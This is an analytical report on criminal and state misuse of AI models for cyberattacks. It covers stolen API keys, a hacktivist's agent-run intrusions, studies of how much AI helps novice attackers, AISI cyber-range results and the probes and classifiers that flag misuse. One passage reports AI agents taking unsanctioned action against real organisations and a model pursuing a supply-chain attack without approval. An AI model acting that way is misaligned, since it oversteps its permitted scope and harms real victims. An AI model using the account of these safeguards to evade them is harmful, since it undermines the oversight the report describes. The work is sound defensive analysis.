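Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* examines one collection of infostealer data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Criminals posted it free on Telegram in August 2026. Researchers found 561 session tokens for Anthropic on 404 of the computers, about one in fifteen. Of those tokens, 164 had not yet expired. The collection also contained 24 working API keys for AI services, though none were for Anthropic's.

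An unexpired token may still be useless, because the owner may have ended the session or limited access to certain internet addresses. But this was a free sample, which sellers use to attract subscribers to larger paid collections that probably contain many more tokens.

Some criminals specialise in one part of the trade in stolen AI access. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that a group called UNC6780 collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other gangs. Techzine's *first large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign run as a supply chain, in which one party scanned the internet for exposed AI systems before the access was checked and sold. The security company Pillar discovered the campaign using honeypots (decoy systems set up to attract attackers), which recorded 35,000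 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Many of these may have come from the same few machines, so the number of attackers could be small.

Demand for stolen access seems to be growing. According to SecurityBrief, Google found that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Buyers of resold access still pay much less than the official price. Techzine reports discounts of 40 to 60 per cent, while Kirk found some of 70 to 90 per cent. These figures may differ because they cover different services, or because stolen access and free credits sell at different discounts.

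### How much the owners lose

A reseller with many customers can use a stolen key far faster than one attacker could. Unit 42 investigated cases in which criminals connected an exposed key to a transfer station within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. Shivam (2026) describes a case from a report by the security company CrowdStrike in which attackers made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or more than 1,600 a second.

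Stolen keys can also leave small companies with large bills. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico whose key was stolen and used for two days. The account comes from a Reddit post by one of the developers, who said Google had not offered to reduce the bill.

| Case | Value of the AI used | Time | Average per day |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
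| METR | About $600,000, in free credits | Three weeks | About $29,000 |
| Developers in Mexico (Maruccia) | About $82,000 | Two days | About $41,000 |
| Worst days in Google's cases (The Hacker News) | More than $100,000 | One day | More than $100,000 |

At the highest rate in the table, a thief would run up $1 million in charges in about ten days. Google found total charges of up to that amount at some organisations.

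These are probably among the most expensive cases, since a company that loses $50 has little reason to call in investigators. Unit 42, Okta and Google each mention a loss of about $1 million, and they may be describing the same victim. All three also sell security products. METR's account is especially useful because METR doesn't sell them and had little to gain from publishing an embarrassing mistake.

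### Where the thieves got the keys

Anthropic says that the keys in the GTG-50020 and ShinyHunters cases came from its customers' environments, and that neither group broke into Anthropic's systems. The company has an interest in saying so, but cases reported by other organizations are similar. METR's key came from a researcher's server, and Okta's tokens came from infected computers. In Google's cases, the attackers most often began with exposed or stolen cloud credentials.

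Anthropic counts the many businesses that build on its models as part of the "AI supply chain." It found several attackers using prompt injection to get production keys out of "wrapper" services, which are products built around another company's AI model. One of these businesses may hold keys for several AI companies, as the vendor that GTG-50020 attacked did.

AI companies still have some influence over how much a stolen key costs its owner. Unit 42 says many of them set no limit on use and send the bill only at the end of a billing period. Okta notes that Anthropic and OpenAI let customers cap the spending on a key. METR couldn't set a limit on its key at the time of the theft, and it doesn't name the company that issued the key.

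## Has AI lowered the skill and resources a serious attack needs?

GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist, used stolen API keys to run AI for a month at other people's expense. During the campaign, the hacktivist broke into at least 14 organisations and built a website that exposed people's political ties. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning minor hacktivists into "advanced persistent threats", a term security companies usually reserve for well-resourced groups that work for governments.

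### One hacktivist and 42 targets

In spring 2026, the hacktivist GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, along with the companies that supplied their software. The hacktivist got into at least a third of the 42 targets Anthropic tracked.

French reporters were more specific than Anthropic about the victims' politics. *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d'organisations* (Loupia, 2026) describes about forty organisations linked to the French far right, including a political party that nobody had identified. Euronews' *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d'extrême droite françaises* (2026) also places the victims on the French far right. Anthropic refers only to "the targeted political movement", but the hacktivist named the website's search tool "fafsearch", and "faf" is French slang for a far-right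 activist.

The hacktivist used a framework that managed subagents, which scouted systems, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. Claude was probably not the only model involved. *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite* (Paquette, 2026) reports that at least one Chinese AI helped collect and sort the personal data.

The methods varied from victim to victim:

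- On at least four websites, the hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, to become an administrator without a password. Claude helped to develop and debug the exploit in a single session.
- A platform for managing political campaigns had left a search function exposed. The hacktivist's agents queried it repeatedly and copied about 140,000 records, which included users' political opinions.
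- On another victim's server, the hacktivist installed a backdoor. The hacktivist also collected passwords as people submitted them and tampered with the backups, so that restoring the site would probably have restored the infection.
- At a media outlet, the hacktivist added a script that recorded technical details of thousands of readers' browsers, while looking for the editorial staff's sign-in sessions.

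Anthropic estimates that the hacktivist took 12 to 26 gigabytes of database dumps. The stolen material included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, payment data, and student applications, some from minors.

The hacktivist then combined this material with tens of millions of rows from data breaches carried out by other people, including national health identifiers and information from the justice system. Suppose a nurse named Claire once donated €20 to a party. The party's donor list might contain little more than her name and email address, but a stranger could match it with older breaches to find her phone number. The hacktivist published the combined data on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people connected to the movement.

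Building such a site is tedious because each set of leaked data has names, phone numbers and identity numbers in its own format. The programmer has to convert them all to one format before a search can match them. Anthropic says one person created the whole platform.

### Labour, expertise and profit

Anthropic's argument about skill and resources contains three separate claims: AI replaces labour, AI replaces expertise, and AI makes unprofitable targets worth attacking.

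If AI replaces labour, attackers can do more of what they already know how to do. GTG-50029 is good evidence for this. The hacktivist carried out fourteen break-ins in about a month, roughly one every two days, and also had a search engine to build. Some of the break-ins may have been quick, since one flaw gave access to at least four websites, but a person working by hand would have struggled to keep up this pace.

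If AI replaces expertise, attackers can carry out attacks they don't understand. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), an essay published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier distinguishes skill from ability. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Congress they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, and hacking of that kind took skill. "Script kiddies", who ran attack tools written by others, had some of the ability with almost none of the skill. Schneier argues that AI is widening this gap much faster, although he thinks skilled attackers still get better results from it.

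The claim about profit is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a criminal thinks that an attack on Marlow Tiles has a 2 per cent chance of bringing in $50,000. On average, the attack is worth:

0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000

The criminal would leave Marlow alone if the attack cost $5,000 in skilled labour, but attacking makes sense if agents can do the work for $300.

| Cost of the attack | Average return | Average profit or loss | Chance of success needed to break even |
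| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| $5,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 loss | 10% |
| $300 | $1,000 | $700 profit | 0.6% |

The criminal still gets nothing from 98 of every 100 attacks, so the cheap attack pays reliably only if it is repeated against many firms. Attacking forty firms like Marlow would cost $12,000, compared with $200,000 at the old price, and give about a 55 per cent chance of at least one payout.

This calculation leaves out the risk of prison and the time it takes to negotiate with a victim. Defenders can also make the attack unprofitable. If better security at Marlow cuts the chance of success to 0.5 per cent, the attack is worth only $250 on average.

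Anthropic makes the same argument more generally, writing that AI reduces an attacker's costs but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so "previously marginal targets" become viable. We can't tell from its cases whether this is happening, because most of the victims it describes, such as ministries, airlines and large software suppliers, were attractive before AI. A rise in attacks on small firms that criminals used to ignore would be better evidence. The argument also doesn't fit GTG-50029, a hacktivist who apparently wasn't trying to make money. Hacktivists are limited by their spare time and savings, and this one used AI to do more in the time available and stolen keys to avoid spending their own money.

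### Skill and risk among 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts, which included many more attackers than Anthropic's case studies. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They then scored each actor's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the actor posed, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact.

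Besides developing malware, 64.7 per cent of the actors used AI to disguise files or code. The small group who used it to move between machines inside a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Because skill is part of the risk score, Guru and colleagues removed it from the score before comparing the two. The correlation was 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for only about 8 per cent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an actor used was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The median actor used 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues think might have suggested a well-resourced operation five years earlier.

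Anthropic concludes that orchestration now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones better than skill does. Orchestration means setting up AI to link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. The main example is GTG-1002, the suspected Chinese state group that Anthropic reported in November 2025. It received the maximum score of 100 while using 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors did.

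The study supports the finding about skill better than the one about orchestration. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so Guru and colleagues couldn't count it across all 832 actors and compare it with skill. Their measure of skill may also mistake an expert who leaves everything to Claude for a beginner, which would weaken the correlation. The score measures how worrying the misuse is and doesn't predict whether an attack will work, so a high-scoring beginner may never have broken into anything.

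Even if orchestration matters most, the need for it may not stop many people from carrying out a serious attack, because an attacker who can't design a system of agents may be able to download one. Anthropic found that GTG-50029 and GTG-50020 used publicly available frameworks that supply much of the necessary structure.

### Experiments with novices

In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. They ran the trial at the research institute RAND for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated multi-stage attacks. Only a randomly chosen half could use leading AI models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

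AI made little clear difference. Most of the measured gains were small enough to be due to chance, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for more technical participants. It helped novices most with the first questions, which suggests it was more useful for starting an attack than for finishing one. The AI refused requests from half of the people who had access to it.

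These results don't rule out a moderate benefit. The 157 participants were divided by skill and by access to AI, so each group was fairly small, and a trial of that size can easily miss a real difference.

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues found a clearer effect in a smaller experiment. They gave 38 novices eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might try, some with code written by mid-2025 models and some with only the internet. Over 101 attempts, the novices with AI code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.71, so the benefit could be anything from slight to substantial. In a separate task-by-task analysis, the novices with AI code also did better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

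Results from one hacking contest suggest that AI agents can hinder novices. In this type of contest, called capture the flag, teams exploit deliberate flaws to find hidden pieces of text. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on one run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams were much more productive with agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them. However, Hack The Box didn't assign the agents at random, so the beginners who used them may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

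Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, offer an explanation. They studied 41 people in a 24-hour university contest and read 2,299 messages between the players and an AI assistant. Novices often wrote vague prompts, left out important details or kept asking for new answers in the hope that one would work. The researchers concluded that the players often held the model back.

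They tested this by giving the same challenges to AI agents that wrote their own prompts and chose their own tools. The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place, and its AI usage cost about $96.

RAND found something similar when it reused the challenges from its first study. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave them to Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the first study had up to eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that showed no real knowledge of hacking and intervened only when a process got stuck.

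The two RAND studies differ in both the model and how people used it, so they don't show which change mattered more. But the second is much closer to how the attackers in Anthropic's report worked in 2026. A novice no longer has to understand each answer and type the next command, because the agent does both. The second study is the best evidence that AI can replace expertise, and it makes the weak results from 2025 chatbots a poor guide to what novices can do now.

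Contest challenges are still easier than real attacks because the player knows that a flaw exists, finding the hidden text confirms success, and usually nobody is trying to throw the player out. Experts in Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* stress that attackers also need precision, knowledge of the target and resources. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that their test left out active defenders, who may be using AI too.

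#### Money still helps

AI agents may reduce the expertise an attacker needs, but attackers with more computing power may still have an advantage. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes tests of seven models on two simulated networks, one requiring a 32-step attack. Letting a model process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million improved its performance by up to 59 per cent, and the person running it needed no particular technical skill.

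UK AISI found that each tenfold increase in computing improved performance by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker who can afford ten times as much computing therefore keeps an advantage, even over someone using the same model. If a state can simply buy more AI than a small group can, Anthropic's claim that AI has "leveled the playing field" between them is too strong. Small groups can narrow the gap by using stolen keys, at least until the owners notice.

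### What the attackers could already do

Several of the attackers in Anthropic's report already had relevant experience. The Russian-linked spies probably belonged to an experienced state agency. GTG-50020 had broken into hotel booking platforms before it turned to AI companies, and one of the students in the Changsha group had interned at a security company. AI mainly saved them time or extended skills they already had.

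Anthropic says little about what the hacktivist, GTG-50029, could do before using AI. The hacktivist scanned for exposed keys, exploited an undocumented flaw and tampered with backups. These steps could point to a capable programmer, or Claude could have suggested them. Anthropic doesn't say who came up with each idea, so its claim that AI transformed a "low-level" hacktivist is hard to check.

The attackers also used mostly familiar methods. Anthropic acknowledges that they relied on stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing, and that no operation depended on an entirely new technique. The WordPress flaw was new, but of a well-known type. A sceptic could reasonably say that such attacks never needed much expertise, so AI has removed only a small obstacle.

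Anthropic replies that AI has changed the economics of attacks, though not the methods. It cites the speed of some break-ins and the number of victims a single operator handled in parallel. This is a good answer to the objection that the methods are familiar. A firm whose customer list is copied is no better off because the method is ten years old, and copying the lists of forty firms in a week does more harm than copying one.

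But the volume and speed of the attacks mainly show that AI replaces labour. They don't show how much these attackers depended on AI for expertise, because none of Anthropic's cases includes a record of the same person working without it. GTG-50020 comes closest because it has a history of earlier break-ins, but Anthropic doesn't say how long those took or whether the group used AI for them.

### Sophistication as a clue to who is responsible

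The strength of a polished operation as a clue to a government's involvement depends on how rarely other attackers produce such work.

Take 1,000 invented intrusions, of which states carried out 100. Suppose that 80 of the state intrusions look sophisticated, and that only 18 of the other 900 do. An investigator who finds a sophisticated intrusion can then be fairly confident that a state was behind it:

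80 / (80 + 18) ≈ 82%

Now suppose that AI raises the number of sophisticated intrusions by criminals and hacktivists from 18 to 270, while the states carry on as before:

80 / (80 + 270) ≈ 23%

The same evidence now points away from a state. Nobody has published the real figures that would show how far the clue has weakened.

In a post that Martin quotes, David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, compares this change to the effect of commercial spyware. Once companies sold advanced spyware, governments could use it without being able to build it. Investigators could still trace the spyware to a few suppliers, whereas many unrelated attackers use the same AI models and free frameworks.

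Anthropic suggests that attackers are now easier to tell apart by intent than by sophistication. Investigators can look at whom the attackers target, what they do with the data, and whether they reuse servers from earlier operations. Microsoft linked the hotel campaign to Midnight Blizzard partly from the choice of victims. GTG-50029's search site fits a political activist, since a blackmailer would usually demand money before publishing anything.

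Investigators can also misidentify an attacker by relying on the apparent motive. A foreign government trying to damage a French party could steal its membership list and publish it while posing as a local activist. Nothing public suggests that this happened here, but the published facts about the victims and the website don't rule it out. A wrong guess could lead a government to blame another country for a crime that its own police should handle.

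Investigators can also no longer infer much about the number of people involved from the amount of work, because agents that work in parallel, day and night, can make one person look like several. Anthropic describes GTG-50029 as one person, while Paquette leaves open whether the culprit was a single hacker or a team. In tests by Sperisen and colleagues, one AI model took advantage of progress that a different model had already made on the same system. In a real network, investigators could mistake the traces of two unrelated intruders for those of one.

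## How much did Claude do without human direction?

Agents can only make one person look like a team if they work without constant supervision. Anthropic found that supervision varied widely, often within a single operation. Sometimes Claude just helped a programmer write code, and at other times groups of agents attacked several victims at once for days.

### The range of autonomy

Anthropic describes three main ways in which attackers used Claude, from least to most autonomous:

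- Engineering help: an attacker talks to Claude much as a programmer would, and Claude helps to write malware, phishing kits or surveillance tools.
- Directed operations: Claude runs commands on victims' networks, collects credentials and copies data, while a person decides on each target. Anthropic's example is GTG-20006, the Russian-linked spies.
- Autonomous operations: systems of agents scout, break in and steal from several victims in parallel for hours or days, with little human input. Anthropic's examples are the extortionists (GTG-50014), the group that attacked AI companies (GTG-50020) and the hacktivist (GTG-50029).

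Anthropic also found work that ran on a schedule with nobody involved. The Changsha group, GTG-10007, ran its thirteen collection agents this way, and GTG-20006 scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage. The fake reseller, GTG-50021, falls outside this range because it used Claude mainly as a lure.

Anthropic gives no example of engineering help, but some of the groups it calls autonomous also got this kind of help from Claude. The hacktivist developed the WordPress exploit with Claude's help, and an extortionist used Claude to help build tools for exporting a software supplier's data. The range therefore classifies individual tasks better than whole groups.

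GTG-50020 had two attack systems with different amounts of supervision. The one Anthropic calls "human-directed" worked through the operator's target files. In the one it calls "autonomous", a freely available testing platform sent agents to look for flaws in a target's web applications. The group let these agents exploit any flaws they found on live systems without a person's approval.

### Who did what at each stage

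In the table below, "built" means AI wrote or changed tools, "ran" means AI carried out steps of the attack, and "people" means a person made decisions or directed the work. A blank cell means Anthropic describes neither AI's role nor a person's decisions at that stage of the case.

| Stage | GTG-20006 (spies) | GTG-50014 (extortionists) | GTG-10007 (Changsha group) | GTG-50020 (AI company attackers) | GTG-50029 (hacktivist) |
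| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Choosing targets | People | | Ran | People | |
| Reconnaissance | Ran | Ran | Ran | Ran | Ran |
| Preparing tools | Built, people | Built | Built | | Built |
| Breaking in | Built, ran | Ran | Ran | Ran | Ran |
| Exploring the network | Ran, people | Ran | Ran, people | | Ran |
| Copying data | Ran | Built, ran | Ran | Ran | Ran, people |
| Keeping access | Built, ran | | | | |
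| Using what they took | Ran | Built, people | Ran, people | | Built |

Some of the entries for GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 are based on a single sentence about all three groups. In it, Anthropic says their agents carried out reconnaissance, exploitation and theft, but may not mean that each group's agents did all of these things.

AI carried out some of the reconnaissance and some of the data theft in all five cases. Both tasks involve a lot of repetitive work, and mistakes are often easy to correct. For example, an agent that misidentifies one of a ministry's sixty servers can check it again. Anthropic says much less about how AI helped attackers keep their access, except in the case of GTG-20006.

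### Three descriptions of the Russian-linked spies

Anthropic says that a person made each targeting decision in GTG-20006, that the operator mainly stepped in to edit Claude Code skills, and that some jobs ran with no human involvement. These statements seem to conflict, but they can all be true if they describe different parts of the operation.

Take Olena, the invented procurement officer:

1. An operator decides that her ministry's procurement office is worth attacking. This is the targeting decision.
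2. An AI workflow registers a web address, sets up a server, sends her the phishing email and waits for a result. The operator does nothing unless the emails are unconvincing, in which case the operator edits the skill that produces them.
3. Olena enters the code. From then on, a scheduled job renews the stolen token and copies new files from her cloud storage while the operator sleeps.
4. The operator later wants to reach other machines at the ministry and directs an agent that runs commands there.

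How autonomous the operation looks depends on what one counts. If the job renews Olena's token every hour for 30 days, there are 720 automatic renewals and one human decision, to target her. By that count, more than 99 per cent of the operation was automatic, even though a person chose the only victim. Anthropic's November 2025 estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an earlier campaign is hard to interpret for the same reason.

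The statement that a person made each targeting decision can't apply to everyone whose data the group collected. At the hotels, a person may have chosen the Wi-Fi company and later the Ukrainian official as targets, but nobody needed to choose the other guests.

The scheduled jobs are also weaker evidence of AI autonomy than they first appear, because an ordinary program on a timer can renew a token or copy files. Claude may have written these programs without helping to run them. GTG-10007's collectors are an exception, because Anthropic describes them as AI agents.

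### What people still decided

Anthropic adds two caveats to its account of growing autonomy. The first is that the human attackers remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they stole, which were the parts of the work that mattered most to them.

People had good reasons to keep these decisions. An agent can't easily know which ministry a spy's superiors care about, or how much an airline would pay to keep its passenger records private. Attackers who review the results can also catch false reports of success, which the agents in the Sophos case may have made.

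After attackers choose an organisation to target, they still have many smaller choices to make. GTG-50014's operators often left these to the AI in their vibe hacking. In GTG-10007's reconnaissance, people presumably set the limits of the search, but AI helped decide which systems to examine next.

An operation's autonomy also doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it does. Anthropic writes that in several of the most serious compromises, "a human directed every step". It doesn't identify them, so outsiders can't compare their damage with that of the autonomous attacks. The claim is plausible, though. GTG-10007's thirteen collectors worked unattended, but they downloaded pages that anyone could read. A person guiding Claude one command at a time could do more harm by stealing a country's identity records.

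Autonomy mainly increases the number of attacks that one person can carry out. An extortionist who directs every step might break into two companies a month and take 500,000 customer records from each, or a million in total. Another who leaves the work to agents might break into forty companies a month but take only 1,000 records from each, or 40,000 in total. The autonomous attacks would do more damage only if each theft were larger or there were many more of them.

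### Public agent frameworks

Attackers can download frameworks that give an AI model the software it needs for a long task. Anthropic's example, PentAGI, is designed for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Such a framework generally divides the work among agents, connects them to existing security tools, stores what they find, and gives them the results so they can decide what to do next.

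In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a way of working used in a suspected state-sponsored campaign. It concludes that this way of working has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen the same tools in use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors have told the agency about attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks". The NCSC named PentAGI among them, although Artex was the most prominent in November. It said attackers combined the frameworks with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. Banning an attacker's account therefore may not stop the attacks for long, because the attacker can connect the same framework to another model.

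The NCSC found that the weaknesses these frameworks exploited were not new, and that the frameworks gave attackers only capabilities they could already get. But they worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, learned immediately from failed attempts, and were cheap to run. This fits Anthropic's account of familiar attacks at lower cost.

The frameworks also generate a lot of activity that defenders can detect, though the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier. The risk of detection may help explain why some attackers supervise their agents more closely than others. A spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for months has a strong reason to control what an agent does inside the network, while an extortionist has less reason to worry about being noticed once the data is out, because he will announce the theft anyway.

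### What can a model do alone?

It is hard to tell from a real attack how much human direction the model needed, because an operator may supervise a model that could have managed alone. Researchers can test this more directly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. UK AISI gives a model a goal on these ranges and counts how often it succeeds without human help.

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI thinks the attack would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps.

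Later that spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A newer version of Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

On 1 December, UK AISI published results from a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building the range. The fastest solution took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

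| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Median time and cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
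| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which would be very unlikely for a model that usually fails. But it might not always succeed, even on this network. A model with a 78 per cent chance of success in each run would still succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty.

The models had to take control of the Windows computers in a fictional company's research network. They began with a connection to the network but no account on it. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes how they formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, behavior UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

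Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a well-defended company:

- UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which would otherwise make them refuse some requests.
- The computers had automated protection, but no security team or AI system responded to the intrusion.
- A mistake in setting up the router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines meant to stand in their way.
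- One set of Windows security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and had no real users or cloud services.

OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and UK AISI said its results supported this. According to OpenAI, a model reaches that threshold if it can either plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal, or develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems. Zero Energy mainly tests the ability to carry out a whole attack.

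The evidence on exploiting real products is more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the most difficult category.

### Why tests and real attacks give different answers

A range measures what a model can do alone under known conditions. The attackers in Anthropic's cases could help the model when it got stuck, start with stolen credentials and choose an easier victim. Opus 4.6 failed to complete The Last Ones, but an attacker using an Opus model could still succeed against a real company by supplying a password or correcting a mistake. UK AISI also expects that human guidance, better supporting software or a larger budget could improve results on Zero Energy.

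Real attacks can also be harder than the tests, because a ministry's security staff may notice an intruder and shut off access, and the model's safeguards may block some requests. So the Zero Energy result doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra would break into every company. UK AISI records every failed run, whereas Anthropic's selected cases give no success rate for Claude.

The tests also involved more capable models than the attackers in Anthropic's report used, and UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after the period the report covers. The December result is therefore better evidence of how much work future attackers could leave to AI than of how much Claude did alone in these cases.

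In all of Anthropic's cyber cases, a person wanted the attack to happen, even when agents carried out most of it. But AI agents sometimes take harmful actions that no one wanted. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why one of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack without approval.

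## How did Anthropic detect and stop the operations?

Anthropic says it disrupted all six cyber operations, but it explains much more about what the attackers did than about how it caught them. Other details about detection have to come from its descriptions of its filters, its study of banned accounts, and dates that other organisations published.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic says that in every case it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It describes specific responses to only two groups. It banned the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates' accounts, added measures to catch them if they tried again, and worked with authorities, partners and victims to deal with the threat. It also banned the Changsha group's accounts and added monitoring to find related activity.

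Anthropic doesn't explain what "disrupted" means for the other four groups. The hacktivist GTG-50029 used stolen API keys, so the accounts belonged to innocent customers. Stopping the hacktivist probably meant cancelling keys, since banning an account might have punished a victim.

Anthropic also doesn't say what first alerted it to each cyber case, how long each attacker worked before Anthropic acted, or whether any of them came back. In the September report's section on influence operations, however, it credits a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner with exposing a Russian-run operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. In its November 2025 report on GTG-1002, it dates its detection of that campaign to mid-September 2025.

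How Anthropic first learned of each operation would show how well its filters work. The filters did well if one of them flagged the Russian-linked spies in their first week. They missed an operation if Anthropic learned of it from someone else, such as Microsoft in the spies' case or a customer with a strange bill in the hacktivist's.

Anthropic has good reason to keep some of this secret, because attackers can also read the report and avoid whatever gave them away. That reason applies less to dates, since an attacker would learn little from knowing that an account had run for, say, eleven weeks, though the figure might embarrass Anthropic. David Agranovich, the Google security specialist whom Martin quotes, warns that companies will stop sharing such findings unless someone encourages or requires them to continue.

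The hacktivist's campaign lasted at least a month. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, so their operation lasted at least that long. Anthropic doesn't say what ended the campaign or the use of the key. The key's owner may have noticed the theft and replaced the key.

The overall dates are also unclear. Anthropic writes in one place that it disrupted the cyber operations over the past six months, which would mean since about March, and in another that the report covers activity it disrupted from December onwards.

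### Classifiers and probes

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, but attackers keep looking for ways around its safeguards and sometimes succeed, as the September cases show. The company therefore also runs filters to detect misuse.

One kind of filter is a classifier, an AI model that sorts text into categories. It checks whether a user's request and Claude's answer look like, for example, malware development. SC Media reports that Anthropic trained the classifiers for Claude Fable on exchanges that broke its cyber rules and on attacks generated by its internal automated testers.

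The other kind is a probe, which examines the model's internal activity. As Claude processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, known as activations, from which it works out what to write next. Some patterns in these numbers tend to appear when the model is doing a particular kind of work. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total is high enough. With three invented activations of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, and weights of 1, 3 and −2, the total is:

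(1 × 0.2) + (3 × 0.9) − (2 × 0.1) = 2.7

If the threshold is 2, the probe flags the exchange. A real probe may use thousands of activations, and its developers set the weights by training it on harmful and harmless examples.

Anthropic introduced six cyber probes alongside Claude Opus 4.6, according to Cyber Security News. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the probes were meant to flag possible misuse in real time and that Anthropic was expanding its ability to block traffic it identified as malicious.

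Probes need little extra computing, because Claude produces the activations anyway. They may also be harder to fool with careful wording, because Claude has to work out what the code should do even if an attacker makes the request sound innocent. However, a technician at Olena's ministry who asks Claude to take apart the spies' implant may trigger much the same activations as the spies did when they wrote it.

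### Why people still investigate

Even an accurate filter raises many false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of every million sessions are malicious. A probe catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless sessions. An equally accurate classifier then checks only the flagged sessions.

| Stage | Malicious sessions left | Harmless sessions left | Share that are malicious |
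| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Before screening | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the probe | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the classifier | 90 | 100 | 47% |

If Anthropic banned everyone the probe flagged, it would ban more than a hundred harmless users for each attacker. The second stage, a classifier, leaves 190 sessions, few enough for people to read. In practice the result would probably be worse, because the classifier may misclassify some of the same requests as the probe. SC Media describes a similar order in Fable's safeguards, which screen the model's activations first and then use a classifier.

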